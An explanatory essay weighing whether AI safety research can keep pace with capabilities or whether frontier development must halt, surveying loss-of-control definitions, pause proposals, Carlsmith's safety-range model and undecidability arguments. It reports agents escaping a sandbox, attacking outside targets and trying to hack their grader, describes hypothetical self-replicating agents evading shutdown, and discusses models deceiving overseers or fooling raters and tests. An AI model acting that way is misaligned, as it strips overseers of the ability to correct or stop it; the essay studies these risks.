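# Can safety research reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, or must AI development be halted?

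## The question and the argument for a halt

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their intentions and they can no longer correct, restrain or shut it down. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this possibility in the early decades of computing. Today a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and employ researchers to keep those models under human control. Some researchers think this safety work can keep up as the models improve. Others think it cannot, and that companies must therefore stop building more capable AI, either until safety research catches up or permanently.

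### The terms

There is no generally accepted definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on, among other things, whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". If a company lost control of a model for an afternoon and then switched it off, that would count as a loss of control under the European definition but not the Singapore one. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with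 three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain; a "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The argument for a halt is about the severe end of this scale.

In a mild case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment OpenAI had set up for them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has imagined a much worse case, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing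 power and spread across networks (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If such agents worked against people and nobody could find all the copies, there would be no way to shut them all down.

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, through larger training runs or better methods. For example, a company might train a model with more computing power so that it can find software flaws its predecessor missed. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. For example, a team might order a model to shut down under many different conditions and count how often it finds a way around the order. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes both kinds of research in an economic model of a laboratory. Capability research advances the frontier, while safety research builds up knowledge that lowers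 the hazard of every later AI model, where the hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Both use the same computing power, which paying customers also want. The two kinds of research overlap, since an AI model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product.

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems speed up the research that produces their more capable successors. A model writes the code and runs the experiments for training the next model, which then does the same job faster. Some of this has begun. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building its own next generation, and Axios reported in the same month that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges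 AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the complete form as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. That has not happened yet, as OpenAI wrote in a September post that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes. The process matters to the question of a halt because, if each model shortens the wait for the next, safety researchers have less time with each one and will get less done unless AI speeds up their work as well.

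### What a halt would stop

The public argument began with a fairly modest request in an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter, which now has more than 31,000 signatories, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would meanwhile write shared safety protocols. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research, or on systems already on the market. The signatories wanted to pause only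 the most advanced capability research and to use the six months for safety research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the AI capabilities of the time, and that making superhuman intelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long", far longer than the letter's six-month pause. The article called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. It also proposed a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, to be lowered over the years as training methods grew more efficient. No laboratory paused, and when the six months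 ran out, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less hardware, so a limit on hardware alone becomes less effective as research continues. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore also prohibit research aimed at superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task), including work on algorithms. The drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They expect the ban to affect a fairly wide range of AI research but do negligible damage outside AI.

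Another argument is that safety research itself should stop because it makes models easier to sell and the race easier to defend. Amodei (2026) concedes part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example. A company sets a stronger example when it is in front, Amodei writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

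These demands have little in common except the word they use. A government could both adopt the Future of Life Institute's request and pay for more safety research, but a critic who thinks that safety research speeds up the AI race would object to the payment. Below, a halt means stopping frontier capability research indefinitely, or until developers have shown that their systems are safe. A pause is shorter or more conditional, ending after a set time or once a stated condition is met.

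### The argument in four premises

MIRI puts the case for a halt in a few lines. Progress on safety has failed to keep up, the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction, and so the world needs an enforced moratorium "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. AI beyond some level of capability brings loss of control, unless people know enough about safety to prevent it.
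2. That knowledge will not arrive in time if capability research continues.
3. A halt would let it arrive.
4. Governments can make a halt hold, and a halt does less harm than it prevents.

Therefore, development should halt.

Premise 1 is about systems beyond the safety range, which is the highest level of capability that a developer could build or deploy safely with present knowledge. It is not about the models of 2026. Yudkowsky wants developers to know how to build superhuman systems safely before they try, because he thinks a failure with one would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

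A person can reject any one of the four premises and accept the rest, and the resulting policy depends on which one they reject. If premise 1 is false, there is no catastrophe ahead, and governments can treat AI as they have treated other powerful technologies, by dealing with harms where people use it.

Someone who accepts the danger but denies premise 2 will let capability research run and spend more on safety. But the word "continues" in premise 2 leaves the speed of that research open. Amodei thinks that safety work cannot keep up with the present pace but could keep up with a slower one. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of getting a model's aims to match what people intend. This view denies premise 2 as it stands and leads to pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities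 without stopping it. Defenders of a halt therefore have to show that slower development would fail too, not just development at full speed.

Premise 3 can fail in two opposite ways. First, safety researchers may learn mostly by studying powerful models, in which case a halt would deprive them of the models they need. Amodei believes this was true in 2023, when slowing down to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but he considers the models of 2026 good enough to learn from. On this view, developers were right to press on in 2023 and are right to slow down now. Second, it may be that no amount of research could ever make a superhuman system controllable, in which case the reasonable demand is a permanent ban, not a halt until research succeeds. Between these extremes, extra time helps only to the extent that safety research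 can use it to reduce risk, and nobody knows how productive that research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes this question central.

Premise 4 makes one claim about a halt's feasibility and another about its downsides. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, denies that a halt is feasible. "We can't pause," he said in September 2026, as Axios reported, "because the Chinese won't pause." The policy that follows from this view is to stay ahead. Amodei denies both claims, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits, above all in medicine. But someone who doubts only that a halt would hold could support building the means to make it hold. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support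 an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They took no position on when anyone should use these tools.

### Sceptics of loss of control

Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known case against premise 1 in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, can be important and still be a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. AI does good and harm when it is used, so a laboratory advance changes little until institutions adopt it, and they do so most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor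 looked at about fifty applications that predict how individuals will behave, such as those assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still used statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed.

They also think the debate should focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect people and organisations to keep that power, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, its harms will resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence will make matters much worse. This warning is an objection to premise 4 as much as to premise 1.

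*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors open ChatGPT on their own, and in one study 76% had used it for clinical decisions. More importantly, AI laboratories are the first to adopt their own models, with great skill and little regulation, and self-improvement needs no other adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to rise gradually, without a sudden break. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no break but replies that a continuous rise can still be dangerously steep.

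The reply seems right on this point, because the caution of hospitals and courts does not slow a model that works inside the company that made it. But the sceptics have evidence of their own that the curve may not be very steep. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, and that Anthropic's own chart of its work still showed zero at the highest level of automation.

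Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, defended the normal view "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as through recursive self-improvement. The September note goes further, describing human bottlenecks in AI research as a good thing because they give people points at which to oversee the process. Full self-improvement could break that balance, and Narayanan would rather governments regulate this closed loop than limit computing power. This position is much closer to premise 1 than Narayanan's was in 2025. Both sides accept that a process with no people left in it could escape control, but they disagree about how near it is and what else would stand in its way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm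 and recover, and count alignment as only one defence among several.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, takes a harder line in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine, that one may not even be possible, and that talk of self-improvement is a way of discussing science fiction without touching the technical details. In the same week, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest open questions in mathematics. Such a proof makes it harder to be sure what present methods will never achieve, though it is a long way from a machine that nobody can control.

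Much scepticism of this kind is about timing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the belief in coming superintelligence into separate claims, each of which combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A reader who doubts only the speed has not rejected premise 1. Slower progress weakens premise 2 instead, because it gives safety researchers more time.

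### The dispute at the end of 2026

The heads of the laboratories have moved towards the critics. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. That same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Lotz reported that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the next round of pre-training, the first and longest stage in making a model, until at least January, while OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These are steps to slow development, but Amodei still rejects a halt because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic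 would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI already thinks companies cannot build AI safely, at least for any system built soon and with methods like the present ones.

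## What it means for safety research to keep pace

Premise 2 is that safety knowledge will not arrive in time if capability research continues. Whether this is true depends on what "in time" means. A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives an exact definition.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines two levels of AI power for each developer. The safety range is the most powerful system the developer could build or deploy safely, and the capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a developer deploys AI safely if and only if its safety range is above its capability frontier. Safety research keeps pace as long as the safety range stays above the frontier.

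Weak AI systems meet the condition without any safety research. A chess program from the 1990s, for example, could not escape anyone's control. The safety range therefore starts at the level where AI first becomes dangerous, and safety research has to extend it from there.

No powerful system is perfectly safe, so "safely" has to mean "with an acceptably low chance of failure." Carlsmith's model works with any such standard, but someone who tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe will put the range higher than someone who tolerates one in a million, even if they agree on all the evidence.

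The word "could" causes more trouble. In the comments under Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025), the next essay in the series, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it could deploy safely in practice. Wentworth doubts that any company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. Carlsmith replied that the model leaves out this and other complications for simplicity. The practical limit is the relevant one for deciding whether to halt development, because a safety method protects nobody if the company fails to apply it.

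Each developer also has its own range and frontier. A careful company may stay well within its range while a rival with an equally strong model but weaker safeguards is already outside its own. Because a single system escaping control could harm everyone, the condition has to hold for every developer whose systems are strong enough to be dangerous.

### What moves the two levels

Carlsmith names three factors that determine whether a developer stays within its range. Safety progress extends the range. Researchers might find better ways to shape what a model is trying to do, or give it fewer opportunities to do harm, for example by securing the outside computers that a rogue model would try to break into. Capability restraint restricts how far the frontier advances, through a company's own caution, promises that rivals can verify, limits on computing power, or law. Risk evaluation shows developers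 where the range and the frontier are, and where the next training run is likely to put them, without changing either.

Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak torch to find it with (risk evaluation). They also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime (capability restraint).

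Safety research and restraint depend on each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of today's safety research is risk evaluation, such as tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden aims, and that it loses most of its value if nobody can act on the results. A company gains little by learning that its new model is unsafe if competition forces it to release the model anyway. A larger safety budget may therefore improve safety less than it seems to. Likewise, a company that stops building stronger models but does no safety research is no better prepared when it starts again. According to Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, safety work has to either outpace the growth of capabilities or restrain it.

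### Why speed alone does not settle the matter

Whether safety research keeps pace with AI development depends on where each starts as well as how fast each moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier stands at 40 and rises by 8 points a year, while the safety range stands at 60 and rises by 5. The 20-point lead shrinks by 3 points a year, so it lasts nearly seven years, by which time both levels have passed 90. If developers had no reason to go beyond 90, safety research would have been good enough even though its lead shrank every year.

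Now suppose that the range stays at 60 for five years, while researchers work out the theory they need, and then rises by 30 points a year. Over seven years the range gains 60 points and the frontier gains 56, so safety research is faster on average. But the frontier passes the range after two and a half years and stays above it for more than three. If people lost control for good during that time, the later progress in safety research would not help them.

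Working on safety and capabilities in parallel succeeds if, for every level of capability that anyone builds, developers are able to build it safely by the date one of them first does so. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the same point in terms of stages, at each of which people need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. Because the condition must be met at every level, Carlsmith prefers rules that apply afresh at each new level to a single long pause after which the race resumes.

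Faster development brings *B(L)* forward and can also reduce what researchers know by that date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. They therefore expect less safety progress by the time developers reach any given level. This holds only if all else is equal, which may not be the case if stronger models make safety researchers much more productive.

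A developer can also meet the condition without knowing how fast AI will advance, by refusing to build AI at a given capability level until safety for that level is ready. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk about company safety policies, Painter sees this as a merit of tying safeguards to capability levels. Painter says that much of the debate about AI policy stems from different intuitions about the speed of progress, and that people who disagree about the speed can still agree on what a company should do if its model reaches a certain level.

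### An example in which money helps and one in which it does not

In a hypothetical example, a company expects to build a model with a dangerous level of capability in January 2030. In January 2027, its 100 safety researchers start the safety work for that level, which will take 500 researcher-years.

In case A, any number of people can share the work. A hundred researchers would need five years and finish in January 2032, two years after the model arrives. Two hundred would finish in July 2029, six months before it arrives.

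In case B, the total is still 500 researcher-years, but 100 of them go into a chain of four studies. Each study takes 25 people one year and cannot begin until the previous one ends. For example, each might follow a training method through a year of use, and researchers might need its results to design the next study. The chain takes four years however many people the company hires.

| Safety researchers | Case A: safety ready | Case B: safety ready |
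|---|---|---|
| 100 | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| 125 | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| 200 | July 2029 | January 2031 |
| 400 | April 2028 | January 2031 |

In case B only a delay can close the gap, but spending more on researchers can shorten the delay. The company must delay the model by two years if it keeps its 100 researchers, or by one year if it hires 25 more. Either way, the researchers have to keep working during the delay.

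Some steps in research cannot be skipped or run in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two teams with twice the resources of one may just do the same work twice, and that many experiments consist of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten any single one. However, Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, is writing mainly about capability research, which the same limits would slow down. These limits would therefore favour a halt only if safety research had the longer chain of sequential steps, and better tools might shorten either chain.

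### Three meanings of "cannot"

Safety has to be ready in time, but it need not be developed faster than capabilities. Critics of parallel work sometimes say that it cannot be developed faster, which is beside the point if taken literally. But "cannot" can mean at least three things, and they call for different policies.

The mildest meaning is that safety research will not be ready in time if developers keep dividing their effort as they do now. That is case A with 100 researchers, and the remedy is to give safety research more money, people and computing power. Evidence that safety is behind today supports this claim but establishes nothing stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that many commentators think safety research is advancing much more slowly than capabilities. Even if those commentators are right about the present effort, a much larger one might achieve more. Outsiders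 have also known little about how laboratories divide their resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track.

A stronger claim, case B, is that no division of effort would be enough while capability research continues at anything like its present speed. This would call for a pause, or at least slower development. *AI for AI safety* contains an argument that could support this claim. AI systems will increasingly do the work of capability research. If they cannot speed up alignment research as much, because that work still has to wait for people, then without a great deal of restraint developers will probably soon have systems too capable to control. Carlsmith does not accept this premise and is fairly optimistic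 that AI can do alignment research as well, but still thinks that researchers will need as much time as they can get if the problem turns out to be hard.

In practice the two claims overlap. A company that moves computing power from training new models to safety research makes *S(L)* earlier and its own *B(L)* later, and if it moves all of its computing power, it has halted development. The difference is clearer for an industry than for a single company, because rivals can keep building no matter how one company uses its budget.

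The strongest claim is that safety research will never be ready for some level of AI. Then *S(L)* has no date, and only a permanent ban on building that level would be enough. This claim needs an argument that control is impossible, and slow progress so far doesn't show this. Carlsmith would call a successful ban a "costly non-failure", in which people keep control of AI but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

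MIRI's leaders have held a view between the last two. As Carlsmith understands their strategy, they want a global pause and then a programme to enhance human intelligence, because they do not think people should attempt alignment at their current level of ability. On this view, safety research may eventually succeed, but more funding for today's researchers would not speed it up much.

### Jumps, sudden failures and ranges nobody can measure

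Real levels may not move as smoothly or visibly as the two described so far. Anthropic scores its models on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so the higher level arrived about four months early. A safety team that had planned to be ready three months ahead would have been a month late.

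The jump did not continue. Anthropic put its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, only about one point above the old trend, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. But the frontier is the highest level a developer has reached, so a weaker next model does not lower it. To stay safe, a developer needs a lead at least as large as the biggest jump it might make in one step.

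A safety method can also work up to some level of capability and then fail without warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that most current alignment techniques are likely to work only for a limited range of capabilities. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The raters might catch every bad answer until the model becomes clever enough to write bad answers that look good. The same raters would then keep giving high ratings, so the company's records would not show that the model had passed the range in which the method works. A method's past success shows that it works for models up to the present one, but does not guarantee that it will work for the next.

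Such a failure would upset plans that rely on a steady relation between capability and risk. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024), a plan for how a laboratory could succeed at AI safety, explicitly assumes that risk tracks capability fairly predictably. If a method fails suddenly, risk can rise sharply while capability barely changes. Bowman also thinks that developers must solve the core safety problems before they reach the most capable systems, because after that point they are unlikely to recover from major errors.

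The definition is hardest to apply when nobody can measure the safety range. Even the frontier is hard to locate. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, distinguishes tests of whether a model could do something if it tried from tests of when it would try, and argues that careful engineering can make tests of ability reliable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), however, concludes that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities or reliably forecast those of future models. The difficulty seems to be growing. METR, which tests frontier models, has reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The safety range is even harder to locate than the frontier because it depends on how safety methods will work on systems that nobody has built yet.

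A developer can be within its range without knowing it, because the people who decide whether to build the next model have only estimates. They can be confident that the model will stay within the range only if their lowest plausible estimate of the range is above their highest plausible estimate of where the model will put the frontier. This will seldom be true when the estimates are very uncertain, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers must stop if they have to show that the next model is safe, but can continue if critics have to show that it is dangerous. Much of the disagreement about a halt is about who should have this burden, and people who agree on every estimate can still disagree about that.

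Laboratories are now looking for measurable substitutes. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common capability limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that this measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A model could therefore become considerably more capable while its pretraining loss stayed the same. The milestone is also an imperfect substitute, because a laboratory could reach it and still leave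 its safety range if its monitoring stopped working at the next capability level.

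## Whether an AI more capable than people can be controlled at all

The case for a permanent ban depends on an argument that control is impossible. The most rigorous attempts to make that argument start from a theorem about ordinary computer programs.

### From the halting problem to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program until it stops confirms that it finishes, but waiting cannot confirm that it will run forever, because it might stop a moment later. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell the two kinds apart for every program and input. Computer scientists call the task of telling them apart the halting problem, and they call a question "undecidable" if no procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time.

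The proof works by contradiction. Suppose there is a perfect checker, which correctly predicts whether any program will finish on any input. Someone can then write a program called Contrary, which reads a program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that the program finishes, and stops if the prediction is that it doesn't. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is not perfect.

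In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "yes" at some point. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

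Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then harms people if T finishes.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes and does none if T runs forever.
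4. Asking Harm about the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. So Harm cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is complicated enough to contain any program. It follows that nobody can build a controller that lets the machine act if and only if it will do no harm. They add that nobody could reliably tell that a superintelligence had arrived, because being superintelligent is also a property of behaviour.

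### What undecidability leaves open

The proof is valid, but it concerns a controller that must judge every program correctly. A real controller can instead refuse to run any program it cannot show to be safe, which means it will reject some harmless programs but run no harmful ones.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads an AI assistant's programs before they run. One such program searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when the paper appeared in November. The gatekeeper can see the program open the safe if it does, but cannot establish that the program is safe by watching it behave well. It can still reject the program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable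 list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program.

A time limit also makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. This takes a lot of computation, and no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. In tests on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that hard cases come from adversaries and seldom arise by chance. That is less reassuring if a superintelligence working against its overseers writes the programs. But even then, a hard case would only get the program refused, and the overseers would lose some useful work.

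Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and are confident for all practical purposes that none will. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot answer that question.

An engineer can design a program so that a limit on its behavior is easy to prove. Suppose a neural network of any size outputs a temperature setting for a greenhouse, and the last line of code sends the heater either that number or 25, whichever is smaller. The heater will never receive a setting above 25 degrees, whatever happens inside the network. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible greenhouse program whether it keeps to this limit, but the engineer only needs to prove it for this one.

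*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every possible model, whether it is aligned. It also argues that engineers could instead guarantee alignment by design, by building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned.

### From checked code to trained networks

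In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified, saying it worked only for narrow classes of programs, such as train scheduling. But people had already applied it to more ambitious programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic compiler for the programming language C, as an early landmark from 2005. In such projects, people write the proof and a computer checks every step. Writing the proof used to take experts years.

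AI can now help write formal proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to turn the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, argues that the same skill could make proofs about software much faster and cheaper to produce. But in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can produce more code in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that verification has not kept up.

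Even if proofs were easy to produce, they would not establish a trained network's aims. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies numbers. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and a proof that the code multiplies correctly reveals nothing about the aims those numbers produce. A proof also needs an exact statement of what must not happen, and "never manipulate anyone" is not exact in the way that "never above 25 degrees" is. The impossibility proofs avoid this difficulty by giving each program a labelled harmful operation, such as opening the safe, but a real model's harmful acts have no such label.

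Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Nayebi proves that, in a simple game where a person may switch the agent off, an agent that maximises these goals always waits for the person's decision. If the agent has learned the goals imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most a constant times the size of the error.

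The bound for a single round of this game requires the error to be small in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training. Nayebi calls the remaining work an ordinary machine-learning task of covering enough data and generalising from it. Critics of present methods would say that this task is the whole problem. Some researchers expect training to make models more likely to accept correction, while others fear that it will produce models that guard their own goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that "no result currently adjudicates" between them.

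### Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case that control is impossible. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) first argues that the burden of proof falls on those who think control is possible. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they devote many resources to it, and nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is possible. Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

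The case against control rests on limits to what people can explain and predict. A full account of a large network's decision would contain billions of numbers, which nobody could follow, and a short account would leave most of them out. Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot foresee every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who did could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is smarter. He concludes that people cannot fully control a machine if they can neither follow its reasons nor foresee its actions.

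The argument from unpredictability is weaker than it seems, because control requires predicting only that a system will not do anything catastrophic, not each step it will take. *Unpredictability of AI* itself grants that people can usually predict what an intelligent system will do overall without knowing the steps. For example, a beginner cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program but can safely predict that it will win. However, the beginner can predict this only because the program is known to be trying to win. A trained network's aim is uncertain, so whether people can predict that it will avoid catastrophe depends on what training produces.

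Yampolskiy also sets a standard so high that most engineering would fail it. He concludes in the 2020 paper that people can have "Safer AI" but never 100% safe AI, and that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues from Yampolskiy's thesis that frontier development must stop. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either good enough or not.

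Whether control is good enough depends on the probability of losing it, which no impossibility theorem provides. A 1% chance of losing control each year adds up to about 63% over a century, while a one-in-a-million chance each year adds up to about 0.01%. Only the first risk would justify a ban on these grounds. Yampolskiy does not think safety research is pointless, and told Hunt that it might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%.

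### The first critical try

Yudkowsky strongly supports a halt but rejects the claim that controlling an AI more capable than people is impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that this claim covers every possible design for a mind, including human minds, some of which are nice. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, explicitly makes no claim about what is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky also doesn't demand perfect safety, and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

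Yudkowsky argues that developers can make mistakes and correct them while an AI is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, a mistake leaves nobody to correct it. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on weak systems, then rely on them the first time they build a strong one. But strong systems will have options that weak ones lacked, and some problems will appear only at high levels of ability. For example, a model cannot deceive its programmers about its aims until it is clever enough to think of doing so.

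Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him by making him the mock dictator of your town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up if he abuses his power, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could trick a weak AI into believing it has a chance to take over, but the AI they need to worry about would not fall for the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, as with some space probes, but they argue that this happens only when engineers understand what they are building far better than anyone understands AI.

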